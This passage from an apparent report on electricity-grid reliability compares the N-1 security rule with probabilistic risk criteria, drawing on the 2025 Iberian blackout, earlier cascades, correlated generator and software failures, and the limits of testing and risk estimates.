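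Several of the experiment's assumptions probably make the probabilistic criteria look better than they are. The simulated N-1 operator used corrective action only as a last resort, while many real operators already plan some corrective actions under N-1. The formula also has no term for a corrective action that fails. GARPUR warns that leaving out such failures biases the results towards corrective action, and the three-line example shows how serious they can be. The simulation treated failures as independent and equally likely in all weather, which can make multiple failures look much too rare. The model checked steady flows and did not simulate the seconds after a fault, when a grid can become unstable.

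The simulation also treated each hour separately, so the cost per unit of lost supply stayed the same however long an outage lasted. The evidence is stronger for the third criterion than for the unconstrained one, because the cost of lost supply is less certain than the cost of running power stations, and the unconstrained criterion's advantage depends on accepting thousands of times more lost supply at an estimated price.

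### Who loses supply

Heylen and colleagues also measured how evenly interruptions fell on consumers, using an index that runs from 0 (everyone's supply is equally unreliable) to 1 (all the interruptions fall on a few). Under the unconstrained criterion, an operator has a reason to cut off the users with the lowest value of lost load first. On the stressed five-node grid, the index was 0.35 under N-1, 0.82 under the unconstrained criterion, and 0.58 with individual caps.

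On the 24-node grid, the index fell instead, from 0.97 to 0.88. Very few interruptions occurred under N-1, but nearly all of them hit the same places. The unconstrained criterion spread a much larger loss over more people, so a lower index doesn't mean that anyone was better off. The users who lost most under N-1 might still prefer it, because its total loss was about 17 seconds a year.

Individual caps were a good compromise on the five-node grid, where they cost almost the same as forbidding planned shedding and held lost supply to 0.19 minutes a year. On the 24-node grid, they saved only 0.3 points more than forbidding planned shedding.

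### When N-1 is too strict or too lax

Ovaere and Proost use a simpler model to work out how much spare capacity an operator should keep. Two regions have lines between them that can carry *K* in total, and the operator schedules a flow of *k*. The net benefit is

*S*(*k*) − *EIC*(*k*, *K*) − *c*(*K*),

where *S* is the benefit of sending cheap power to the expensive region, *EIC* is the expected interruption cost and *c* is the cost of the lines. With the lines already built, the operator should raise the flow until one more megawatt adds as much to expected interruption costs as it does to the benefit. The best flow is lower when lines fail often or lost load is expensive, and higher when the price gap between the regions is large. Under N-1, the operator may load four identical lines to 75% of their total capacity, whatever the weather or the prices.

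In their numerical example, each of the four lines has a 0.02% probability of being out of service, lost load costs €5,000 per MWh and a widespread blackout costs €100 million an hour. A blackout becomes more likely as the overload after a failure grows. The best loading is 81%, compared with the 75% that N-1 allows, so N-1 is slightly too strict, and moving to the optimum raises the net benefit by 3%. At a higher failure probability, the best loading matches the N-1 limit of 75%. If lines fail more often still, it falls below 75% and N-1 is too lax.

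The same error affects decisions about what to build. In this example, a planner who follows N-1 would build 4,444 MW of capacity, while the best amount is 4,197 MW. Where N-1 is too lax, planners may build too little. Extra lines also improve reliability less than one might expect, because operators following N-1 use the new capacity to carry more power, up to the same 75%.

### Studies of real networks

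The clearest saving on a real network comes from Norway. GARPUR reports that Statnett, the national grid operator, used a probabilistic method to compare ways of expanding the grid in the south-west. The more secure option reduced expected interruption costs by much less than it added to investment costs. Choosing the cheaper option saved about 25%, or €130 million. In another Norwegian study, the research institute SINTEF found that raising the transfer limits for one region would cut the cost of power significantly, with little change in expected interruption costs.

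The French operator RTE simulated four criteria, including N-1 and two probabilistic versions, on a corridor in south-east France. It found that a probabilistic approach should give about the same reliability as today at a lower operating cost. All three results come from simulations by organisations developing the method, not from records of outages under a new rule.

Dutch law has gone further in applying cost-benefit tests to N-1. The Netherlands used to require its grid to survive a failure even while another component was out for maintenance, which is close to requiring it to survive two failures. The government then added the words "unless the costs exceed the benefits". *Development and application of a cost-benefit framework for energy reliability* (De Nooij, Baarsma and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for applying the new wording, using failure probabilities, interruption costs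 and investment costs. Its case study found that N-1 during maintenance was highly unlikely to make the country better off, but this leaves open whether ordinary N-1 is worth its cost.

Another Dutch analysis, by the economic research institute SEO Economisch Onderzoek, looked at two upgrades that would bring more of the grid up to N-1 and found that both cost more than they were worth. But the only benefit it counted was more reliable access to the emergency number, so it doesn't show whether the upgrades would be worth their cost overall.

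Since January 2021, a Dutch decree has listed the contingencies that are exempt from N-1, with limits on the resulting interruption. On lines between 110 and 220 kV, for instance, a failure may cut off up to 100 MW of consumption for ten minutes, or 500 MW of generation for two weeks. The limits are looser for generators because an interruption harms them less than it harms consumers. Solar and wind farms can therefore use capacity that the grid would otherwise hold in reserve, if the operator can disconnect them quickly after a failure.

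D-Cision's *Evaluatie van de AMvB N-1* (2023), an evaluation for the Dutch government, found no measurable effect on reliability after two years. There had been too few failures to draw a conclusion, and only one such connection, of about 70 MW, was operating. The grid companies expected to add more than 1,000 MW that year.

The potential gain is larger now that the Dutch grid is short of capacity. *Onderzoek zwaarder belasten*, a later study for the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate, cites an estimate that grid congestion costs the country €40 billion a year. It considers letting consumers use the reserve capacity as well, and recommends that the N-1 requirement in planning apply for perhaps 99% of the time. This could technically free about 30% more transport capacity, but the study's initial estimate of a realistic gain is 10%. The gain depends on how many large users, such as factories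 and data centres, would agree to be cut off after a failure, and on how much extra risk the grid companies would accept.

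## What single-failure tests miss

N-1 can waste capacity, as it does on the congested Dutch grid, but it can also pass a grid that is close to a blackout. The test removes one item at a time, so it leaves out failures that happen close together. A study that checks the limits after the first failure and stops there can miss a chain of further failures. The test also covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. Because the result is only a pass or a fail, two grids can both pass even though one is far more likely to cut off its users.

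### Losses that come close together

An illustrative grid of 1,000 elements that each fail independently once in ten years has about 100 failures a year. Operators typically allow 15 minutes to recover from a failure. The chance of another failure in that time is about 0.3%, so two failures overlap about once every three and a half years.

Most such pairs would do no harm, because the two elements would be far apart. But failures are not independent. A storm or a shared fault can disable several elements at once, so close pairs are more common than calculated here. In Britain's power cut of August 2019, several generators disconnected at almost the same time. More than a million customers lost supply for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

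The 1,000 elements form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A computer might be able to test every pair, but a grid that had to survive all of those double failures would be very expensive to run. Under an N-2 rule, for example, the two-line city could not import any power. Planners therefore test only selected pairs, and to select them well they need to know why two elements might fail together.

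### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that this affected 55 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which concluded that many interacting factors caused the collapse (summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*). The blackout was the first on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

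Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it, while lightly loaded lines can supply it. Conventional power stations can vary how much they absorb as the voltage changes, but wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

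The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power and voltage started to oscillate. The first oscillation, at 12:03, came from the controls of a single renewable plant. In the second, at 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Operators knew this pattern well and followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines, cutting exports to France and changing the control mode of a direct-current link. They also disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.

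These measures damped the oscillations, but Bialek explains that they also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power being exported, each line carried less power and absorbed less reactive power. The grid then collapsed in under 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
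| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces trip, disconnecting 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of the continental grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its final report, gives the sizes of the three trips, which together removed about 2,000 MW in roughly 20 seconds. Each trip took away generators that had been absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and overvoltage protection disconnected other plants too.

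Automatic load shedding made the voltage problem worse. It is meant for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. When the generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and the equipment disconnected pumps and then customers, as designed. But disconnecting demand raises the voltage. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, load shedding spread the voltage problem into the northern half of the country.

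Only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Connecting more might have helped, but staff had to do it by hand and did not have time.

### Whether the grid was N-1 secure

Two trade publications report that the grid met N-1 on the morning of the blackout. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) cites the panel's factual report of October 2025, in which a regional coordination centre found no N-1 violations during operational planning. Digital Substation says the grid was N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning.

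The panel's own summary and briefing slides don't mention N-1. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, comes closest. It reports that a generator in Andalusia was unavailable that day and that Red Eléctrica concluded from its morning security assessments that it did not need a replacement. This fits the trade press accounts but does not confirm them.

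Even if those accounts are right, a planning calculation based on a forecast would not show that the grid still met N-1 at 12:32, after half an hour of emergency switching. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage control that morning. It notes that control rooms typically rerun their contingency analysis every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can change the grid before the next run.

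The voltage readings are better evidence of what an N-1 test could miss. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission voltage there rose from 417.9 kV to about 424 kV, still well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. An engineer who simulated that loss and checked the voltage at that substation would have recorded a pass, even though the next plants tripped 19 seconds later.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains how this can happen. Standard contingency analysis calculates the steady voltages on the transmission grid after each loss. But the relays that disconnect a plant often measure voltage elsewhere, such as on the plant's side of its transformer, where it may already be too high. Bialek also points out that engineers have worried much more about low voltage than high voltage.

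Some limits were also designed for slower changes. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale doesn't count high voltage as a violation until it has lasted 30 seconds, according to an excerpt from the panel's final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

### Counting the failures

Red Eléctrica argues that the event went far beyond what N-1 covers. It lists 18 circumstances and numbers some of them as successive failures, from N-1 for the first oscillation to N-12 for the loss of a nuclear power station. If twelve independent failures occurred, no practical single-failure rule could have prevented the blackout.

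But the count of failures is too high, and Red Eléctrica has an interest in a high one. Its report describes a cascade in which each disconnection raised the voltage, causing more disconnections. In a planning study, disconnections that follow automatically from a failure count as part of that failure. If the Granada trip was enough to cause the rest, the grid was not N-1 secure, whatever the calculations had shown. It is hard to tell whether the trip was enough, because falling renewable output and other changes were also raising the voltage in that last minute.

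Other items on the list are not losses of equipment. Red Eléctrica says conventional power stations were running but did not absorb the reactive power the rules required. An N-1 study normally treats a component as either in or out of service, so a power station that generates electricity but fails to control voltage counts as healthy unless the model includes the poor performance.

Small solar installations were another gap. Red Eléctrica estimates that after the second oscillation, nearly 700 MW of output was lost from units smaller than 1 MW, including household panels. It could not observe these units directly and saw only an unexplained rise in demand. An operator can put the loss of such units on a contingency list only if it can estimate how many there are and when they will disconnect.

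The parties still disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica blames power stations that did not control voltage and plants that disconnected while the voltage was within legal limits. The Energy Institute reported that Aelec, the Spanish utilities' association, blames Red Eléctrica for not arranging enough voltage control. The expert panel found faults on several sides, including ineffective voltage control by conventional stations and many protection settings that did not follow the rules, but it did not assign liability.

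Spain had also had warnings before 2025. EPRI reports that the country had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits, and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. UKERC concludes that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. An N-1 study takes account of this history only if someone uses it to change the list of failures, the model or the limits.

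### Blackouts in which operators broke the rule

In two earlier cascades, operators were not meeting N-1 when the blackout spread. On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Shortly after 3 p.m., a high-voltage line touched a tree and tripped. NERC's rules gave the local utility, FirstEnergy, 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but its alarm software had failed and its operators did not realise they needed to act. Two more major lines tripped within 36 minutes of the first, and the wider cascade began about an hour after it. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated NERC's rules by not restoring the grid to a safe state.

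On 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators, found that the grid no longer met N-1 afterwards. Staff had relied on judgement instead of running the N-1 calculation. Overloaded lines then tripped in a cascade that split the continental grid into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

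Defenders of N-1 can fairly say that these events show poor compliance rather than a bad rule. FirstEnergy might have prevented its blackout by adjusting its grid after losing the first line, and E.ON Netz might have prevented its own by running the calculation and postponing the switching. The Ohio case also shows that the rule depends on operators knowing the state of their grid. A list of lost lines and generators would not include a failed alarm system, because that failure does not overload any line.

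This defence is weaker for the Iberian blackout. Power stations there appear to have broken rules on voltage control and protection settings. A grid operator can run every required N-1 study while the plants on its grid behave differently from its model.

### How N-1 shapes a growing grid

Each of these blackouts is a single case, and none shows how often N-1 prevents a cascade. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, studied that question by simulating a grid that grows for decades. They used a standard test grid with 118 nodes, based on part of an American utility's network. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

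1. Demand grows by 0.005% on average, with random variation from place to place. If one step represents a day, this is about 1.8% a year.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random.
3. The model adjusts the power stations to keep flows within limits, and sheds load only if it must.
4. Any line that became overloaded may fail too. If one does, the model repeats the adjustment, and the cascade continues until no more lines fail.
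5. The planner upgrades some lines according to a fixed policy.

Under the N-1 policy, the planner tests the loss of each of the ten lines whose failure would be most severe, and upgrades any other line that would overload. Under the alternative policy, the planner upgrades lines only after they fail in a blackout. Ren and colleagues ran 50,000 steps, equivalent to about 137 years, and kept the last 30,000, by which time the pattern of blackouts had stabilized.

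The N-1 grid had fewer small blackouts, but the two policies produced almost the same distribution of large ones. The N-1 grid also needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it delivered. If a blackout's cost is proportional to the load shed, which Ren and colleagues call a crude assumption, large blackouts carried more than twice as much risk as small ones, so N-1 mainly reduced the smaller part of the risk.

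One reason is that demand keeps growing to use the spare capacity that upgrades provide. Ren and colleagues compare this to widening a road, which reduces congestion until traffic increases to fill it. An upgraded grid is safer at first, but under either policy the planner does nothing more until growth has eroded the margin enough to cause a failed test or a blackout.

The simulation does not show that N-1 is useless against large blackouts, because it did not include a grid with no policy. It also left out voltage collapse, faulty protection and human error. The planner chose the ten contingencies from the initial grid and never updated them, whereas a real planner would revise the list as the grid changed. But when Ren and colleagues extended the list from ten contingencies to fifty, the distribution of blackout sizes hardly changed. Cutting it to one produced many more small blackouts.

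### Unequal risk among grids that pass

An operator who chooses the cheapest plan that meets N-1 will often end up on the N-1 boundary, the set of operating states that only just pass. Kirschen and Jayaweera (2007), in *Comparison of risk-based and deterministic security assessments*, found that the expected cost of outages varies along this boundary, so two states that both only just pass can carry different risks.

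For example, a hypothetical city uses 150 MW and buys all of it from two distant power stations, one to the north and one to the south. Each station has its own pair of 100 MW lines, and the operator's list contains only single-line failures. N-1 therefore allows the city to take up to 100 MW from each station.

The northern lines cross exposed hills, where a storm brings down both lines once in ten years. A storm brings down both southern lines once in a hundred years. When a station loses both lines, the city loses that station's power for five hours and the other station cannot make up the difference. Twice a year, one of the southern lines trips alone. If the remaining line cannot carry the full flow, the operator sheds the excess for an hour.

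| Power from the north | Power from the south | N-1 | Expected lost supply per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 50 MW | Passes | 52.5 MWh |
| 50 MW | 100 MW | Passes | 30 MWh |
| 45 MW | 105 MW | Fails | 37.75 MWh |

The plan that relies mainly on the north meets N-1 but loses 75% more supply than the plan that relies mainly on the south. It also loses more than the plan that fails N-1, which has frequent but small outages. If the northern station were slightly cheaper, an operator following N-1 would choose the riskiest of the three plans.

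Neither passing plan loses any supply when a single line trips, so the difference comes from failures outside the list. Adding the loss of both lines in a pair to the list would not help the operator choose, because both plans would then fail. To rank the plans, the operator needs to know how likely each double failure is and how much supply it would interrupt.

### What a longer list can repair

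Defenders of N-1 can reply that operators should add failures to the list as they discover them. This has worked for some gaps, such as the protection failures that NERC's broader P5 test now covers.

A better test could also catch some overvoltage cascades. Albustami and Taha propose one that checks each possible event in turn, as N-1 does, but calculates the voltage at every plant's protection relay in the seconds before the relay would act. If the event would cause a second plant to trip, the method searches for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent the second trip. They tested it on four standard test grids and on a 2,000-node grid designed to reproduce the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relay's time window.

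These were simulations, and Albustami and Taha already knew what kind of cascade to look for. The method also requires each plant's relay settings, and where data are missing, it may not be able to show that the plant is safe. Spanish operators would have had to collect much of this information first, especially for small solar installations.

A longer list does less to prevent large cascades that begin with an unusual combination of failures. There are too many combinations to guard against them all, and in Ren and colleagues' simulation, adding forty single-line contingencies made almost no difference. Engineers also can't list a failure that nobody has thought of. Before April 2025, few would have listed a cascade in which disconnecting customers made the problem worse.

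Even with a very long list of contingencies, the operating states that pass would still differ in risk. Each new contingency excludes some states, but the rule still treats all those that pass as equally good.

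## What risk estimates miss

A risk estimate can distinguish between two plans that both pass N-1, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities that go into it. Analysts often reach a low figure by multiplying the probabilities of several failures, which is correct only if the failures are independent. They also have to estimate the probabilities of events too rare to observe in tests, so the result depends on a model that may be wrong.

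### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components or safeguards from one shared cause, such as a flood that reaches both a pump and its backup. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Suppose two layers of protection each miss a dangerous event with probability *p*. The analyst assumes that a fraction *β* of each layer's misses have causes that defeat both layers at once, and that the remaining misses are independent. The probability that both layers miss is then about

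*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. The table compares the result for *β* = 0.1 with the result for fully independent layers.

| Each layer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if *β* = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

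Shared causes matter more as the layers improve. When each layer misses 10%, coincidences still account for nearly half of the joint misses, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by less than a factor of two. When the layers are good, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. Cutting each layer's miss rate from 10% to 1% therefore makes the pair about 17 times better, rather than the 100 times that independence would imply.

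Adding layers doesn't help much either if the shared cause defeats all of them. With *β* = 0.1, the ten weak techniques in Dung and Mai's example leave a 1% chance of disaster instead of one in ten billion, so they are no better than the single good technique in the same example.

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, but a real one might defeat only two out of three. *β* also has to be estimated from experience with similar equipment, and there is no such experience for a new kind of safeguard. Finally, a single *β* averages over all conditions. Power stations, for example, may fail almost independently in mild weather but in large groups during a severe freeze.

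### Power stations that fail together

To decide how much generating capacity a region needs, planners traditionally reduce each power station's history to one number, the fraction of time it is unexpectedly out of service. They combine these numbers into a probability distribution for total available capacity and compare it with forecast demand to check whether the region meets a target such as the one-day-in-ten-years standard. Because the method discards the dates of the outages, it treats them as independent.

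Assuming that failures are independent makes large simultaneous losses look almost impossible. If 100 equal stations are each out of service 5% of the time, independently, then 20 or more are out together for about three seconds a year. The grid operator PJM has far more than 100 generating units, yet it lost more than 20% of its capacity at the peak of the January 2014 polar vortex, a spell of extreme cold. It avoided blackouts through emergency measures such as reducing voltage and asking the public to save power.

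Murphy, Apt and colleagues (2018), in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, tested the assumption that generating units fail independently. They used more than two million event records to reconstruct the hourly availability of about 8,000 units from 2012 to 2015. They shuffled each unit's history separately, in blocks of consecutive hours, which preserved the length and frequency of its outages but removed any connection to outages at other units. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how large simultaneous losses in each region could plausibly be if units failed independently.

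In six of the eight regions, the real losses were too large to fit the assumption that units fail independently. They were still too large in five regions after the team removed the two best-known events, Hurricane Sandy and the cold of January 2014. In a second test, which simulated random failures at each unit's average rate, the losses were inconsistent with independence in seven regions, with or without those events. Correlated failures occurred in every season, so a planner could not fix the problem by making an exception for winter.

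Texas was one of the regions where the correlated failures were large enough to threaten the reliability target. The data ended five years before Winter Storm Uri struck the state in February 2021. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) reports that Uri forced 65,622 MW of generating capacity out of service in Texas and the surrounding region and that more than four million customers lost power. It also links the storm to more than 200 deaths from the cold. *Resource Adequacy*, a review by the consultancy ScottMadden, lists interrupted fuel supplies to gas plants, ice, and frozen water and sensing lines among the causes of the outages. The same cold that reduced the power supply also raised demand for power, because people needed more heating.

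In *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) calculated how the assumption that generators fail independently affects the reserve margin (spare capacity above forecast peak demand) required by the grid operator PJM. The usual method, which makes this assumption, gave a margin of 15.9% for 2018/19. When they let outage rates vary with temperature, it rose to 22.9%.

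PJM had bought 26.6%, so the error did not leave it short, but nobody had chosen that amount based on the real risk. The surplus over 22.9% cost $315 million in a year and would have been worth buying only if lost load cost about $700,000 per MWh, roughly a hundred times the usual figure.

### Programs that fail together

Components with no physical connection can also fail together. In the 1970s, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming (unrelated to the N-1 rule), in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at the same time.

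The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs generated to resemble real use.

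Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 inputs in a million. If failures had been independent, two or more programs in a group of three would have failed together on at most about 1.5 inputs in a million, but they did so on about 40. Voting therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable than an average program, whereas independent failures would have made it over 400 times more reliable.

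Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. One of them also argued that a voting system fails only if the programs make similar errors, since otherwise no wrong answer wins a majority. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics' main counterexample was a study that counted identical faults in the code, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults.

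The strongest reply to the critics came from a separate experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three failed on 0.02%, roughly twice the rate that independence would imply. This gap was much smaller than in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The beta-factor model predicts a smaller gap when programs are less reliable, but two experiments on different problems are weak support for that pattern.

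Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for their problem, so reliability figures that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. The dispute continued for years. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the original critics.

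In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 trial cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, which appeared in programs written by different models in different languages. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

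Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful. But much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. The 48 programs are also one sample on one problem, so repeating the experiment could give different numbers.

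### What testing can establish

An analyst could avoid assumptions about independence by testing the whole system and counting its failures, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*.

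Testing can support modest claims. To show that a safeguard misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. Very strong claims are impractical to test. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, American rules for critical aircraft systems amount in practice to at most one failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets that limit, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

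Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testers cannot establish a very low failure rate for redundant software by measuring a modest rate for each component and multiplying, because no feasible experiment can show that the components are independent at the low rates this produces. For example, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if they were independent. A shared fault that struck once in 100 million hours would make the pair fail about 100 times as often. To rule out such a fault, testers would need about 300 million hours without a joint failure.

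The 3/*n* bound also holds only for trials that are independent and resemble real use. A red team that tries 3,000 rewordings of the same jailbreak has run something closer to one independent trial than to 3,000.

For conventional critical systems, engineers fill the gap with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for AI at present because its inner workings come from training and are opaque even to developers. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of them conventionally engineered. This limits how much depends on understanding the AI, but quantifying the combined protection still requires analysts to consider which causes could defeat several guards together.

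### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Where testing cannot reach, the estimate has to come from an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated that probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

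P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

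Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds and give historical examples of each:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
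- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

The chance of error in a typical scientific paper is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis that put the risk of a particle collider in New York destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. They repaired it and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

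According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even if that figure follows correctly from the physical theory, nobody can be that sure the theory is right.

One objection is that a mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the probability. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no activity could ever pass. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the reasoning is wrong. The Large Hadron Collider analysis combines arguments in this way. Black holes would evaporate, and stable ones would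 probably carry an electric charge, so any danger from them would already have appeared in natural collisions. If both of those points are wrong, the survival of dense stars still rules out fast-growing black holes.

Ord and colleagues' result depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, but they admit that we have very little idea what it is. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's estimate would only double. They therefore give a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but they don't provide a more accurate one.

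Suppose a developer writes a safety case to meet Buhl and colleagues' limit of a one in ten million chance of a mass-casualty event per year, and there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious flaw. To meet the limit, the developer must then defend the claim that the chance of such an event is below one in 100,000 per year even if the case is flawed.

### Correcting the estimate

Supporters of probabilistic methods can reply that many of these errors can be fixed. If generators fail together in cold weather, for example, the model should include temperature. Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019) do this in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, where each generator's chances of failing and recovering depend on temperature and demand.

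PJM has also changed its method. Its current model draws the performance of all types of power station together from past days with similar temperatures, so plants that failed together in reality also fail together in the simulation. In *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation*, an independent review that PJM commissioned, Ming, Li and colleagues (2025) found the model sound and confirmed that it reflects the correlated outages of the polar vortex and of Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. They also found gaps. The model does not represent poor performance lasting several days, although they expect this to matter little in the near term. It reduces battery output by a fixed amount instead of simulating battery failures, and it gives old outages the same weight as recent ones, even if plant owners have since protected their equipment against the cold.

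Modeling dependence between failures adds assumptions. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) estimates how much electricity supply Texas would lose over 71 years of past weather. Raising the assumed temperature at which gas plants fail from −8.8°C to −5.8°C roughly doubles the estimate, from about 6 to about 13 terawatt-hours. The outage data were too poor to determine the right temperature for each plant. Including the shared cause is clearly better than ignoring it, but the estimate can still be uncertain by a factor of two.

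Planners can also add a margin to the model's recommendation, as Britain recently did. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) reviews how much capacity the system operator, NESO, proposes to buy. NESO starts with a range of scenarios. For each possible purchase, it calculates how much worse the outcome in each scenario would be than with the ideal purchase, counting lost load if it buys too little and unnecessary capacity if it buys too much. It then chooses the purchase for which the largest of these differences is smallest. For 2027/28, NESO added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the result, bringing the total to 5.0 GW.

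The panel supported the premium, as it had the year before, but called it ad hoc and asked for a more formal basis. The premium kept reliability at the level ministers had accepted in earlier years, as the method came to rely more on simulation and less on a wide set of adverse scenarios. NESO had not calculated the premium from the chance that its model was wrong. The panel also warned that 34 years of weather records may be too few to capture the largest risks, such as several long windless and sunless spells in one winter.

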